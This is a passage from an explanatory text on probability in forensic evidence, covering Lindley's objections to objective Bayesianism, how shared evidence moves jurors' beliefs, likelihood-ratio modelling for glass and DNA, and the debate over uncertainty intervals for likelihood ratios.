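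Many writers on law take a position between Jaynes and de Finetti. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of those who apply probability to trials, including the legal scholar Dale Nance, use the word to mean a degree of belief based on evidence. The belief should come from a conscientious assessment, which may draw on frequencies, common sense and experience. This standard excludes the juror with the theory about tattoos, but two conscientious jurors may still reach different numbers.

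### Lindley's objections

Lindley called the objectivist position "the necessary view". He described his career as a move from frequentism through objective Bayesian methods to subjectivism. He had two objections to the necessary view.

One objection was that it is hard to define what it means for two people to have the same knowledge, and harder still to make it happen. A courtroom comes closer than most places, because the jurors hear the same testimony and the rules keep much other information from them. But the glazier on the jury in the burglary case also knows about windows from years of work. An objectivist can accept this, because the claim is only that people should agree *if* they have the same information. The objection shows only that the claim will rarely settle a real disagreement between jurors.

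Lindley's other, more serious objection was that nobody had found an entirely satisfactory way to calculate the probability without asking what anybody believes. If the evidence fixes the probability, this should be possible. The obvious method is to start with a neutral set of probabilities that represents complete ignorance, then update on everything known. Lindley showed how this starting point can go wrong.

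Suppose you know only that a quantity is a positive whole number. Ignorance seems to require the same probability for every number. That probability cannot be above zero, because enough numbers would then have a total above 1. Suppose you accept zero for each number and ask how probable it is that the quantity is even. Lindley sorts the numbers into groups of three:

- {1, 3, 2}, {5, 7, 4}, {9, 11, 6} and so on, where the nth group is {4n − 3, 4n − 1, 2n}.

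Every positive whole number appears in exactly one group, and each group has two odd numbers and one even number. If somebody told you which group contained the quantity, you would give "even" a probability of 1/3. You would say 1/3 whichever group it was, so it seems that you should say 1/3 now. But the same numbers can also be sorted another way:

- {2, 4, 1}, {6, 8, 3}, {10, 12, 5} and so on, where the nth group is {4n − 2, 4n, 2n − 1}.

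Each of these groups has two even numbers and one odd number, so the same reasoning gives 2/3. Other groupings give any answer between 0 and 1.

The step from "1/3 in every group" to "1/3 overall" is called conglomerability. It follows from the ordinary rules when there are finitely many groups, but it is an extra assumption when there are infinitely many. Anthony O'Hagan, a Bayesian statistician who took part in the published discussion, thought the example was poor because each group has probability zero, which in his view leaves the probabilities within a group undefined. Lindley replied that the probabilities within a group are the tangible ones, and that a uniform distribution over all the whole numbers makes sense only if it means uniform within any finite set. An objectivist can avoid the problem by giving up either conglomerability or the uniform distribution, but can then no longer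 use "ignorant, therefore equal" as a general rule.

Lindley also doubted that the problem arises in practice. Once you know what a number counts, you know something about its likely size, and he challenged anyone to name a real quantity they knew nothing about. The statistician Michael Healy answered that it may still be worth asking what we should believe if we knew nothing.

### When the possibilities are finite

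A court has a finite number of suspects. Equal probabilities over a finite list add up to 1 and give the same answer however the suspects are grouped, so Lindley's contradiction does not arise. But ignorance does not determine which possibilities to list. In the island case, someone who treats all 101 islanders alike gives the arrested man a prior probability of 1/101, while someone who lists only "he did it" and "he did not" and treats those alike gives him 1/2. With the likelihood ratio of 250, the first person reaches 71% and the second reaches 250/251, or 99.6%, the figure the prosecutor got by transposing the conditional.

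The objectivist can fairly reply that the islanders are alike in every known respect, while "he did it" and "one of the other 100 did it" are not alike, so the list of 101 is the right one. Real cases rarely have this symmetry. The possible burglars might include everyone in the town or only those who could have reached the garden that evening, and some will be more plausible suspects than others.

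Forensic scientists have nevertheless looked for automatic methods of setting prior probabilities. In *The Role of the Subjectivist Position in the Probabilization of Forensic Science*, Biedermann (2015) criticises two proposals. One calls for guidelines on "objectively computing prior odds" when identifying the remains of missing persons. The other derives equal prior probabilities in comparisons of marks from the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when nothing favours one over another. Biedermann argues that people may adopt such principles if they wish, but that coherence does not require them, and that their technical names could lead practitioners to think it does.

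Laboratory calculations do involve infinite sets of possibilities. A statistician who models refractive indices needs a standard deviation σ, which measures how much they vary. Suppose that in some unit σ lies between 0 and 1. If all values of σ are equally credible, the probability that σ is below 0.5 is 0.5. If all values of the variance σ² are equally credible instead, that probability is 0.25, because σ is below 0.5 exactly when σ² is below 0.25. Both choices look neutral, but they give different probabilities for the same event. Taroni and colleagues conclude that no prior is really uninformative, because each one expresses a definite opinion.

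Objectivists need not claim that every probability has a number. Keynes denied that, and Franklin agrees with him. Franklin thinks it is enough that some hypotheses are evidently almost certain, or virtually impossible, on a given body of evidence. This largely answers Lindley's demand for a calculation, but it also makes the theory less useful to a jury. An objectivist can tell the juror with the theory about tattoos that 0.99 is too high, but probably cannot say whether the glazier's 0.67 is better than another juror's 0.91.

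### Why anyone should care about another person's prior

David Cox was helping to write a report on whether mobile phones damage health. There was little direct evidence, so much depended on whether studies of animals and cells apply to people. Cox could work out roughly what his own probability was, but he wanted to know what it ought to be, partly because the report had to convince others. When he complained to Lindley about this, he was not asking for a logic of probability.

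He wanted a theory of statistics to cover as much as possible, be internally consistent, and agree with the real world. He thought personal probability did extremely well on the first two, but he gave almost all the weight to the third. He also asked why he should be interested in someone else's prior. He argued that a model of how data arise is different because people can at least partly test it. An expert's prior may be wrong, and he thought it bad in principle to settle questions by appealing to authority.

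Lindley referred Cox to informed clients and also agreed that a personal probability should rest on information. He said that this is why every probability is conditional on what the person knows. He did not understand Cox's remark about agreement with the world. He said that others who raised the point usually meant long-run frequencies, whereas Bayesians deal with the present and keep adjusting their probabilities as evidence arrives.

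This leaves Cox's main question open. A conditional probability shows what information a person used, but not how much weight that information deserves. Two toxicologists could read the same mouse studies and coherently give probabilities of 0.05 and 0.6 that the results apply to people. Future evidence may bring their probabilities closer, but the report is due now. Lindley could ask both for their reasons, or look at how their earlier forecasts turned out. Either would be sensible, but both go beyond coherence, and Cox was asking for something that does.

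The answer to "why should I care about your prior?" depends on your role in the trial. The law gives the decision to the jurors, so their beliefs matter whether or not anyone else finds them persuasive. An expert has no such authority, so jurors need a reason to let the expert's numbers influence theirs. David Bartholomew, another discussant, wrote that knowledge is a collective pursuit, and that what matters is the claim evidence has "on us all, collectively". The legal scholar Michael Risinger (2013), in *Reservations about likelihood ratios (and some other aspects of forensic ‘Bayesianism’)*, accepts that all probabilities depend on minds, but sees limits to what anyone can accomplish by calling them subjective.

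### How far shared evidence brings people together

Subjectivists have their own explanation of why scientists agree. Lindley held that people who start with different probabilities and update on the same growing body of data will typically converge, so what looks like objectivity is really consensus. He hoped that evidence in a trial would have the same effect.

Suppose one juror has prior odds of 1 to 1,000 on a proposition and another has 1 to 10. Both accept a likelihood ratio of one million for a DNA match. Their posterior odds are 1,000 and 100,000. The second juror's odds were 100 times the first's before the evidence, and they are still 100 times the first's afterwards, because both jurors multiplied by the same number. But their probabilities are now 0.999 and 0.99999, which are very close. Weaker evidence has a less comforting effect:

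| Likelihood ratio both accept | Juror who starts at 1 to 1,000 | Juror who starts at 1 to 10 | Gap between probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.090 |
| 100 | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0.818 |
| 10,000 | 0.909 | 0.999 | 0.090 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999 | 0.99999 | 0.001 |

At first, both jurors think the proposition improbable. After hearing evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100, like that for the glass, one thinks it very probable and the other still thinks it improbable. Shared evidence can therefore widen the gap between people's probabilities before narrowing it, and much of the evidence in trials is about this strong.

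Bozza and colleagues answer the fear of arbitrary verdicts by arguing that strong evidence "washes out" the prior, so that judges who start with prior odds of 1 to 2, 1 to 1,000 or 1 to 1,000,000 will reach the same conclusion in, for example, many paternity cases. With a likelihood ratio of one million, these three judges end at odds of 500,000, 1,000 and 1, and the last is exactly undecided. The evidence would have to be considerably stronger to persuade all three. They also write that strong evidence reduces the influence of the prior odds on the posterior odds. It does reduce the prior's influence on the posterior probability, but as they note elsewhere in the article, prior odds ten times as large produce posterior odds ten times as large. A court can still follow their practical advice to try a range of priors and see whether the decision changes.

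These calculations assume that everyone accepts the same likelihood ratio. Suppose the juror who started at 1 to 1,000 thinks that the laboratory mixes up samples about once in a thousand cases, in a way that would produce a false match. That juror's ratio is then only about 1,000, however rare the DNA profile is, and the posterior odds are about even. The other juror still ends at 100,000 to 1. The two jurors' odds differed by a factor of 100 before they heard the same testimony, and by a factor of about 100,000 afterwards.

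O'Hagan made the general point in the 2000 discussion. If likelihoods are personal too, as Lindley insisted, there is no guarantee of consensus. Lindley answered that O'Hagan might be wrong. He considered two hypotheses and a long series of similar observations. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition:

$$\log(\text{posterior odds}) = \log(\text{prior odds}) + \sum_i \log(\text{LR}_i)$$

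The prior contributes one fixed term to the log odds, while the sum of the log likelihood ratios keeps growing as evidence accumulates. If a person's log likelihood ratios are positive on average when H1 is true and negative on average when H2 is true, that person will eventually reach the truth. Two people who both meet this condition will therefore eventually agree, even if their ratios differ.

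An invented example shows how much depends on the condition. A test gives the result "close" 80% of the time if H1 is true and 40% of the time if H2 is true. In fact H2 is true, and 100 tests give 40 close results. One juror thinks that the rates are 60% and 40%. For this juror, a close result has a ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and any other result has a ratio of 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. The combined ratio is

$$1.5^{40} \times (2/3)^{60} \approx \frac{1}{3{,}300}$$

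which correctly favours H2. A second juror thinks that the rates are 50% and 25%, so that the two ratios are 2 and 2/3. Now the combined ratio is

$$2^{40} \times (2/3)^{60} \approx 30$$

in favour of H1, and further tests will make this juror more and more confident of the wrong answer. The second juror might notice that 40 close results fit neither 50 nor 25 very well and reconsider the rates. But nothing in the calculation itself prompts this, because it compares only the two hypotheses. Lindley's condition depends on how the tests really behave, so people cannot confirm it by checking that their own beliefs are coherent.

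Taroni and colleagues state the requirement more cautiously than Lindley did. They write that people with different priors converge if they know the same data *and* share the same likelihoods.

A trial also has to be decided on limited data. A laboratory can measure the glass again, which may settle its refractive index, but nobody can repeat the burglary or find many more neighbours who were looking into the garden. A theorem about what happens as data accumulate without limit therefore does little to resolve a disagreement between two jurors who have heard all the evidence.

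### How subjectivists use frequencies

People agree most readily about probabilities when they have good frequency data. De Finetti used the idea of exchangeability to show that subjectivists can use such data without relying on another definition of probability, though critics sometimes suppose they can't.

Taroni and colleagues give the example of a laboratory that examines ten items from a consignment to learn how many are counterfeit. Each item is either positive or negative, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of results, and the scientist would need a probability for each. But a scientist who judges that the order of the results makes no difference regards them as exchangeable, and gives a sequence with three positives at the beginning the same probability as one with three at the end. Only the number of positives then matters, and it can be anything from 0 to 10, so 11 probabilities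 are enough.

De Finetti proved what follows if you would make the same judgement however many items you examined. Your probability for any particular sequence of n results with s positives must have the form

$$\Pr(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \int_0^1 \theta^s (1-\theta)^{n-s}\, p(\theta)\, d\theta$$

Here θ is the proportion of positives in an endless series, and p(θ) describes your uncertainty about that proportion. You therefore reason as if each item had the same unknown chance θ of being positive, independently of the others. This is the model a frequentist would use, with your beliefs about θ added.

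It also explains why observed frequencies should influence you. Suppose two scientists judge the items in a very large consignment exchangeable. One starts with all values of θ equally credible, like B in the coin example, so the probability that the next item is counterfeit is (s + 1)/(n + 2). The other expects few counterfeits and starts from a p(θ) that gives (s + 1)/(n + 10). Before any test, their probabilities are 0.5 and 0.1. After 4 positives in 10 tests, they are 0.42 and 0.25. After 400 in 1,000, both are about 0.40. Both scientists end up close to the observed frequency, though neither defined probability as a frequency.

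Cox had pressed Lindley on cases where a probability seems to belong to nature. The ratios of 1/2 and 1/4 in Mendelian genetics describe biological processes that were going on long before anyone studied them. Lindley called such quantities chances and kept the word "probability" for beliefs. A chance plays the role of θ, and a person may be uncertain about its value. This distinction gives Cox much of the realism he wanted about genetics, but it helps less with guilt, because there is no series of similar cases to which a chance could apply.

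Exchangeability is itself a personal judgement. In the coin example, B regarded the tosses as exchangeable but C, who suspected that the device drifts, did not. New information can also change the judgement. Lindley gave the example of a doctor's records of whether patients with a disease have a certain symptom. You might think the records exchangeable until you learn the patients' sexes and suspect that the disease affects men and women differently. You could then treat the records as exchangeable only within each sex.

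Applying the New Zealand laboratory's glass count to one attaché case required this kind of judgement. Bozza and colleagues point out that using DNA databases requires it too, since a figure of one in a million may be irrelevant if the donor belongs to an ethnic group that the database does not cover. Similarly, a judge may know that local residents commit 80% of the burglaries in a district. Whether 0.8 is a sensible probability that a local resident committed a particular burglary depends on what else the judge knows, such as that the police caught the suspect at a railway station.

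Objectivists also have to choose a comparison group. Franklin asks how likely a swan in a zoo is to be black if 15% of swans are black but 60% of the animals in the zoo are black. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Franklin believes data-mining methods can solve it by finding which features are relevant to a prediction. If he is right, people with the same data would have a common way to choose the class, but they would still need data on the relevant features, and courts often lack that data.

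The two sides differ most over a judge who knows the 80% figure, has no reason to think this burglary unusual, and still gives a local burglar a probability of 0.1. An objectivist would say the judge has made a mistake. A strict subjectivist can ask for reasons and find them unconvincing, but cannot call the number incoherent. Bozza and colleagues say that stating priors openly would let the parties debate whether the range is reasonable and let an appeal court examine it. That is an advantage over leaving the judge's prior hidden, but a court that rejects 0.1 as unreasonable is applying a standard that does not come from the rules of probability.

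## Whose judgement goes into a likelihood ratio

The judge's figure of 0.1 was a prior probability, and many forensic writers think that personal judgement belongs only in the prior. On this view, the court has a subjective prior and the laboratory adds a scientific likelihood ratio. Aitken makes the fact-finder responsible for the prior odds and says the scientist is concerned only with the ratio. As Lund and Iyer describe it, the attraction is that an impartial expert could work out what the evidence means and leave opinions about guilt to others.

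Lindley thought the likelihood ratio was just as personal. He wrote that the probability of the data given a hypothesis "is also subjective", and that statisticians openly recognise this whenever two of them analyse the same data with different models. He thought it unsound to speak of the true model, but excused it when most people agree on the model, as they do for the heights of fathers and sons.

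A proof by I. J. Good, which Aitken reproduces, may seem to give the ratio a more objective standing. Suppose the value of a piece of evidence depends only on x, its probability under H1, and y, its probability under H2. Now add an irrelevant fact, such as that a coin tossed in another town landed heads, which has probability t under either proposition. The two probabilities become tx and ty, but an irrelevant fact cannot change the value of the evidence, so

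$$f(x, y) = f(tx, ty)$$

for every t. Only functions of x/y have this property. Aitken concludes that the likelihood ratio is the only logically admissible way to evaluate evidence. But the proof starts from x and y and puts no restriction on where they come from. It gives a juror as much reason to use the juror's own ratio as it gives an expert to use the expert's.

### Choices that come before the arithmetic

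Someone must first choose the propositions. Aitken lists four levels at which forensic scientists state them: the offence, an activity, the source of the material, and a "sub-source" level for DNA that nobody can trace to a particular material such as blood. The choice can change the ratio enormously. Suppose a man's flat is burgled and the police find his DNA on the door handle. If the propositions are that the DNA came from him or from a stranger, the ratio may be in the billions. If they are that he did or did not stage the burglary, the ratio is about 1, because he lives there and his DNA would probably be on the handle either way.

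Someone must also decide what counts as the evidence. The models that Aitken reviews use measurements of the glass but leave out how many fragments there were and where on the clothing they lay. Lund and Iyer limit their own glass example in the same way, though they note that finding any glass on a suspect is itself evidence. For fingerprints, some systems replace all the detail in two prints with one similarity score. This makes the calculation manageable, but two pairs of prints with the same score get the same likelihood ratio, even if an examiner would find one pair far more convincing.

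The probability of the evidence under H2 depends on the relevant population, meaning the people or objects from which the trace might have come if the prosecution is wrong. In the English case *R v T*, decided on appeal in 2010, the trace was a set of footwear marks at a murder scene. According to the Open University's *Expert evidence and forensic science in the courtroom*, the prosecution's expert reported a "moderate" degree of support for the view that T's trainers had made the marks, and it emerged later that the expert had used a likelihood ratio to reach that wording. The expert had taken the frequency of the sole pattern from the laboratory's own records, in which about one shoe in five had it, and this contributes a factor of 5 to the ratio. But the expert also told the jury that the makers had produced about a million such shoes, out of nearly 300 million pairs of sports shoes sold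 over seven or eight years. Those figures would give a factor of about 300.

Neither the shoes in laboratory records nor those sold nationally are obviously the right population. Laboratories receive shoes because the police suspect their owners of something, so the records may resemble what offenders wear. National sales include shoes for small children and for people who were nowhere near the scene. Someone who thinks the murderer was probably a young local man would want figures for young local men, which may not exist.

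Investigators have occasionally collected a sample for a single case. In 1967 a girl was murdered in Biggar, Scotland, and a bite mark on her body had unusual features that matched the teeth of a 17-year-old boy. Investigators examined 90 other boys of his age and found that the features were far from common. Somebody still had to decide that, if the suspect was not the biter, another boy of about 17 was. Aitken gives this case as an example of sampling a relevant population, but adds that such sampling is seldom practical. Most databases are convenience samples, made up of whatever material a laboratory happened to have.

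### "Someone else did it" needs prior weights

A likelihood ratio also contains prior probabilities. In Lindley's notation, let x be the data, let θ say which of the two propositions is true, and let α stand for everything else that affects the data but that nobody has settled. The rules of probability then require

$$p(x \mid \theta) = \int p(x \mid \theta, \alpha)\, p(\alpha \mid \theta)\, d\alpha$$

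The first factor in the integral is the probability of the data once all the details are fixed. The second, p(α | θ), is the probability of each set of details before anyone sees the data. It is a prior probability, but not the prior probability of guilt.

H2 nearly always leaves details unsettled, which was Barnard's objection to the bare denial of a hypothesis. If S₁, S₂ and so on are the possible other sources, the integral becomes a sum:

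$$\Pr(E \mid H_2) = w_1 \Pr(E \mid S_1) + w_2 \Pr(E \mid S_2) + \dots$$

Each weight w is a person's probability for that source given H2, and the weights add up to 1. H1 may also need weights if it could be true in several ways.

In the burglary case, the first juror had a likelihood ratio of 100 and the glazier had 20. The weights alone could produce this difference. Suppose both think that a match this close has probability 0.5 if the glass came from the broken window, 0.1 if it came from another window made by the same supplier, and 0.001 if it came from anything else. The first juror gives the supplier's other windows a weight of 4%. The probability of the match under H2 is then 0.04 × 0.1 + 0.96 × 0.001, or about 0.005, and the ratio is about 100. The glazier, who thinks the supplier's glass is common in the neighbourhood, gives them a weight of 24%. The probability rises to about 0.025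 and the ratio falls to about 20.

A small weight can matter a great deal when the evidence is strong. Suppose that a DNA profile would match an unrelated person with probability one in a billion and a brother of the defendant with probability one in a million. If the brother is out of the question, the ratio is a billion. If a juror thinks there is a 1% chance that the brother left the DNA, supposing that the defendant did not, the denominator is

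$$0.01 \times 10^{-6} + 0.99 \times 10^{-9} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-8}$$

and the ratio drops to about 91 million. With a weight of 10% it is about 10 million. The evidence about where the brother was that night may come from a witness whom the DNA expert has never heard.

The weights cancel out, however, if the evidence is equally probable whichever alternative source it came from. Lund and Iyer mention a juror who regards all the alternative sources as random draws from one population and knows nothing that distinguishes them. The glass models below rely on this assumption. But treating the sources alike is again a judgement, and it no longer holds once the juror hears that they include the defendant's brother. Aitken assigns the ratio to the scientist and the priors to the court, but he also says that when there are more than two possible sources, nobody can obtain a likelihood ratio without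 prior probabilities for them.

An expert could leave the weights to a juror by giving a separate probability of the evidence under each alternative. The expert would still have to choose a model for each probability, as the case of window glass shows.

### Lindley's calculation for window glass

In 1977, Lindley modelled the refractive index of window glass, which varies a little from place to place in one window and much more from one window to another. He used normal distributions (bell-shaped curves) for both kinds of variation. In his model, readings from a single window scatter around its average with standard deviation σ, and the averages of different windows scatter around a general average μ with standard deviation τ.

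Lund and Iyer reprint a set of measurements that Ian Evett published in the same year as Lindley's work. Ten readings from a broken window average 1.518458, and five from a suspect's clothing average 1.518472, a difference of 0.000014. To apply Lindley's model, we can take σ to be 0.00004, as a later textbook does, and suppose that τ is a hundred times as large, at 0.004.

If the glass on the clothing came from the broken window, its average should be close to the window's. Both averages are slightly uncertain, and the standard deviation of the difference between them is

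$$\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{10} + \tfrac{1}{5}} \approx 0.000022$$

The actual difference is well within this. The height of the bell curve at that difference is about 14,800. (For measurements on a continuous scale, the heights of curves replace probabilities, and they can exceed 1.)

If the glass came from some other window, its average could be anywhere in the much wider curve for windows in general. Near the middle of that curve the height is about 100. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 14,800/100, or roughly 150. When σ is much smaller than τ, the whole calculation is approximately

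$$\text{LR} \approx \frac{\tau}{s} \times \exp\left(-\frac{(\bar{x} - \bar{y})^2}{2s^2}\right) \times \exp\left(\frac{(\bar{y} - \mu)^2}{2\tau^2}\right)$$

where x̄ and ȳ are the two averages and s is the 0.000022 found above.

The middle factor measures similarity and is 0.82 here. If the averages had differed by 0.00007 instead, this factor would have been 0.006 and the ratio about 1, so the glass would have supported neither side. The last factor measures rarity and is 1 for glass with the most common refractive index. For glass two standard deviations from that index, it is 7.4, which would raise the ratio from 150 to 1,100. A match in unusual glass is stronger evidence because glass from another window is less likely to match.

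Lund and Iyer list the refractive indices of 2,269 samples of float glass, the ordinary flat glass used in windows. Most are close to 1.5175 and a smaller group is close to 1.5192, so a single bell curve does not fit them. Relatively few lie in between, where the glass in this case falls, and only 15 have an index of 1.5185. Since the table goes up in steps of 0.0001, this gives a height of (15/2,269)/0.0001, or about 66, and the ratio becomes about 220.

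Lindley's method allows for this, because the curve for windows in general can have any shape. Statisticians usually draw it by smoothing the data, and must decide how much. When Lund and Iyer applied three curves from the textbook to Evett's measurements, they got ratios of 196, 184 and 72. The ratio of 72 is low because heavy smoothing fills in the dip between the two groups, which makes glass like this look more common than the 15 samples suggest. Someone who thinks the dip might disappear in a different collection of windows has a reason to smooth more than someone who thinks it is real.

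### The lattice and the pyramid

Lund and Iyer wanted to know how much the likelihood ratio could vary if an analyst allowed every model that fits the data. They used the 2,269 samples for the differences between windows, and 49 readings from different places on one pane for the variation within a window.

To decide which models fit the data, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares cumulative curves showing what fraction of readings lie below each value. The test puts a band around the data's curve, and a model passes if its curve stays inside the band. The band gets narrower as the data increase. With 2,269 samples it extends about 3 percentage points either way, but with 49 readings it extends about 19, so some very odd shapes can pass.

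They arranged the possible assumptions about variation within a window in a diagram that they call a lattice. At the top, the curve may have any continuous shape. Below that, an analyst may assume that it has a single peak, or that it is symmetric, and below those, that it is both. Further down come particular families of curves, and at the bottom is the normal curve with a known standard deviation. Each step down adds an assumption and excludes some models. For each of several positions in the lattice, Lund and Iyer recorded the lowest and highest ratios they found. Stacked up, these ranges form what they call an uncertainty pyramid, wide at the base, where analysts assume little, and narrow at the top. The published 2017 article shows the ranges in a chart, but the 2016 version gives numbers:

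| Shape assumed for variation within a window | Lowest ratio found | Highest ratio found |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 16.7 | 12,800 |
| A symmetric family with heavier tails (t, 1 degree of freedom) | 17.0 | 520 |
| Other shapes, symmetric with a single peak | 0.30 | 16,600 |
| Other shapes, with a single peak | 0.058 | 279,000 |
| Other shapes, unrestricted | 7.5 × 10⁻¹² | 164,000 |

The same 15 fragments could support either side, depending on the model. Lund and Iyer's search was also far from complete, because they tried only a small simulated collection of curves in each group. Curves with no restrictions include those with a single peak, so the last row should reach at least 279,000, but it stops at 164,000.

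Some of the extreme ratios deserve little weight. The figure of 12,800 came from a curve for windows in general that Lund and Iyer had smoothed by only 0.00001. The data are recorded in steps of 0.0001, so such light smoothing leaves deep gaps between recorded values, and the glass in this case falls into one. The model treats the glass as extremely rare mainly because the database was rounded to four decimal places. With the same normal curve for variation within a window and the heaviest smoothing the test allowed, the ratio was 33.

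The figure of 16.7 similarly came from a curve that Lund and Iyer built to rise as steeply as the band allows at exactly the refractive index of the fragments. A band of 3 points either way allows nearly 6% of all windows to share that value, and 1/0.06 is about 17. Lund and Iyer admit that an analyst might call this curve unrealistic. They included it because an analyst who sets a rule and then drops the models that look strange is using a different, unstated rule.

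That is a fair demand, and an analyst can meet it by adding a rule against gaps and sudden jumps. Most glass experts would probably accept such a rule, and it would make the range much narrower. But the curves with the gaps and the jump are consistent with the 2,269 samples, so the rule would come from what people know or believe about how factories make glass. A subjectivist would readily admit this. Lund and Iyer object to analysts who report a single ratio as if the data alone had produced it.

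The standard Bayesian way to handle several models is to give each one a probability and average over them. This produces one ratio and limits the influence of a strange model. But averaging settles the matter only for the person who does it because, as Lund and Iyer argue, another person may give the models different probabilities and get a different average.

More data reduce the disagreement only for scores within the range of the data. Lund and Iyer also simulated 10,000 fingers, produced a clean print and a degraded one for each, and had a program score the similarity of pairs. In 100,000 comparisons of different fingers, no score was above 36, while prints from the same finger scored up to 227. For a score of 37 or 38, simple counting gives a denominator of zero and an infinite ratio. Models that pass a test of fit give ratios from a finite lower limit to infinity, so even 100,000 comparisons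 set no upper limit. An analyst who reports a definite number for such a score has assumed how quickly high scores between different fingers become rare.

### When two programs or two people assess the same evidence

Lund and Iyer expect the fewest problems with DNA samples that contain plenty of material from few people. They think thorough checks on such samples would probably lead most people to accept the reported ratio. Samples with little DNA, or with DNA from several people, are harder to interpret. The instrument's output then includes faint peaks that may be real or noise, and some of a person's DNA may not show up at all. Laboratories use programs to calculate how probable the output would be with and without a particular person's DNA in the sample.

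William Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, described a US federal criminal case in which two leading programs analysed the same item. Both results favoured the proposition that the person in question had not contributed to the sample, but STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 24, while TrueAllele gave between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the population used for comparison.

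Thompson compared the programs' results at each tested location on the genome. The programs differed in how they modelled the peaks, how faint a peak had to be before they disregarded it, and how much of the sample they attributed to each contributor. At some locations, TrueAllele also assigned a ratio by an ad hoc procedure. Each difference was fairly subtle, but the programs multiply the ratios from all the locations. If the gap between 24 and 1.2 million were spread evenly over 20 locations, the programs would need to differ by a factor of only 1.7 at each.

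The gap could easily decide a case. Suppose other evidence has led somebody to odds of 100 to 1 that the person did contribute. Dividing by 24 leaves odds of about 4 to 1 that they did. Dividing by 1.2 million gives odds of 12,000 to 1 that they did not. A program returns nearly the same number every time it runs on the same inputs because its designers and users have already made the choices that two human analysts might make differently. This consistency can make the number look like a measurement, but the number still depends on those choices.

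For most trial evidence there is no program or database. In a 1996 book, the statistician Joseph Kadane and the psychologist David Schum separately assessed the probabilities for the evidence against Nicola Sacco and Bartolomeo Vanzetti, two anarchists convicted of murder in Massachusetts in 1921. Much of that evidence was testimony. The ratio for a witness who identifies a defendant depends on how often such witnesses identify someone who was there and how often they identify someone who was not. Suppose one reader thinks a witness would pick out the defendant with probability 0.8 if he had been there and 0.1 if he had not, while another reader says 0.6 and 0.3. Their ratios are 8 and 2, a modest difference, but if three such witnesses identify him and both readers treat them as independent, the combined ratios are 512 and 8.

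### Whether a likelihood ratio can have a margin of error

In 2016 and 2017 the journal *Science & Justice* published a series of articles on whether it makes sense to give a likelihood ratio a margin of error, as is normal for measurements. Charles Berger and Klaas Slooten gave one side's answer in the title of their paper, *The LR does not exist*. If a likelihood ratio is a ratio of somebody's beliefs, there is no true ratio to measure its error against.

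In *Reframing the debate*, Biedermann, Bozza and colleagues likewise argued against putting a probability on a probability. A second sample from the same population will give a slightly different ratio, but in their view this only shows that the ratio depends on the available information, as it should. They allow a scientist to round the ratio. If the numerator is 1, for example, denominators of 0.0100, 0.0101 and 0.0102 give ratios of 100, 99 and 98, and these differences are too small to matter to a juror.

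Aitken co-wrote that article, but two years later he wrote that nobody can comment on the accuracy of a ratio in a particular case because its true value cannot be known. This suggests that a true value exists but is hidden from everyone, which he and his co-authors had denied. He added that it does make sense to ask how accurate a *method* is. People on both sides can accept this, since it concerns how the method performs over many cases.

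On the other side, Marjan Sjerps and colleagues wanted to report the ratio together with the uncertainty that comes from limited data. The psychologist Kristy Martire and colleagues doubted that one expert's ratio could account for all the uncertainty that matters to a court.

Suppose a trace and the defendant share some feature. A scientist has examined 200 people, including the defendant, and only the defendant has the feature. If the scientist starts by treating every possible proportion of the population with the feature as equally credible, the probability that some other person has it is (1 + 1)/(200 + 2), or 1/101. If the feature was certain to appear on the trace had the defendant left it, the likelihood ratio is 101. A second scientist has examined 20,198 people, of whom 199 have the feature. The same formula gives 200/20,200, which is also 1/101, so the likelihood ratio is again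 101.

The two scientists know very different amounts about θ. The first can be 95% sure that it lies between about 0.0012 and 0.027, which corresponds to ratios between about 36 and 830. For the second, the ratios run from about 88 to 117. New data would move the first scientist much further than the second, just as it would move one of the two people who both gave the coin 0.6 much further than the other. People who want an interval say that the court should hear about this difference.

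Biedermann and colleagues would answer that the interval describes uncertainty about θ, not about the likelihood ratio. The population proportion θ has a true value, which one could find by examining everybody, and a scientist can be more or less sure of it. The ratio for the case uses the scientist's probability that another person has the feature. That probability is an average over all the values θ might have, so it already takes the uncertainty about θ into account. For both scientists it is 1/101.

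The subjectivists are right about this calculation, and a listener who treats the interval as the ratio can go wrong. For example, the first scientist's average value of 1/θ is 201, almost twice the correct ratio, because Bayes' rule requires averaging the probabilities before dividing. Intervals are also awkward to combine. If two independent items each have an interval from 36 to 830, multiplying the ends gives a range from about 1,300 to 690,000, which is no longer a 95% interval. But these points do not show that the interval's width is useless to a court. Biedermann and colleagues themselves think scientists may mention that their data were limited and should explain the basis for their probabilities. The interval is a compact way to do this, provided that listeners understand it as a statement about θ.

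An interval might instead describe an expert who cannot settle on one number, like the juror with separate buying and selling prices. Biedermann and colleagues call this an incomplete statement of probability. They say it gives the listener no guidance on which value to use, and that an expert who cannot do better has not evaluated the evidence. The statistician Anders Nordgaard observed that an expert may accept that she can have only one probability and still not be convinced she has found it.

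Critics also complained that experts who merely report their beliefs could say anything. Biedermann, Bozza and colleagues replied in *The meaning of justified subjectivism* (2017) that they had never defended guesswork. They want auditable probabilities based on relevant data, and they quote European guidelines under which an expert who lacks the knowledge to assign a ratio should offer no evaluation. They also reject the claim that a fingerprint match with a stranger is "a practical impossibility", because that means rounding a small probability down to zero without justification.

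Geoffrey Morrison, who edited the series, proposed to confine judgement to the start of the process. The scientist would choose the propositions and the data, and a fixed statistical procedure would then calculate the ratio. Biedermann and colleagues replied that the scientist must still decide to adopt the result as a statement about the case, which makes it the scientist's own probability. Morrison's proposal would make the later steps easier to check and repeat, but the initial choices would still depend on judgement, and in *R v T* the choice of shoes changed one factor from 5 to 300.

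Martire and colleagues were asking about a juror's doubts about the expert, which are separate from uncertainty about θ and from the expert's own hesitation. A juror might wonder, for example, whether another competent expert would have chosen a different model. The expert's own ratio cannot include such doubts, however carefully the expert averages. Biedermann and colleagues answered that when Berger and Slooten wrote of a ratio that includes all uncertainty, they meant all of one expert's uncertainty.

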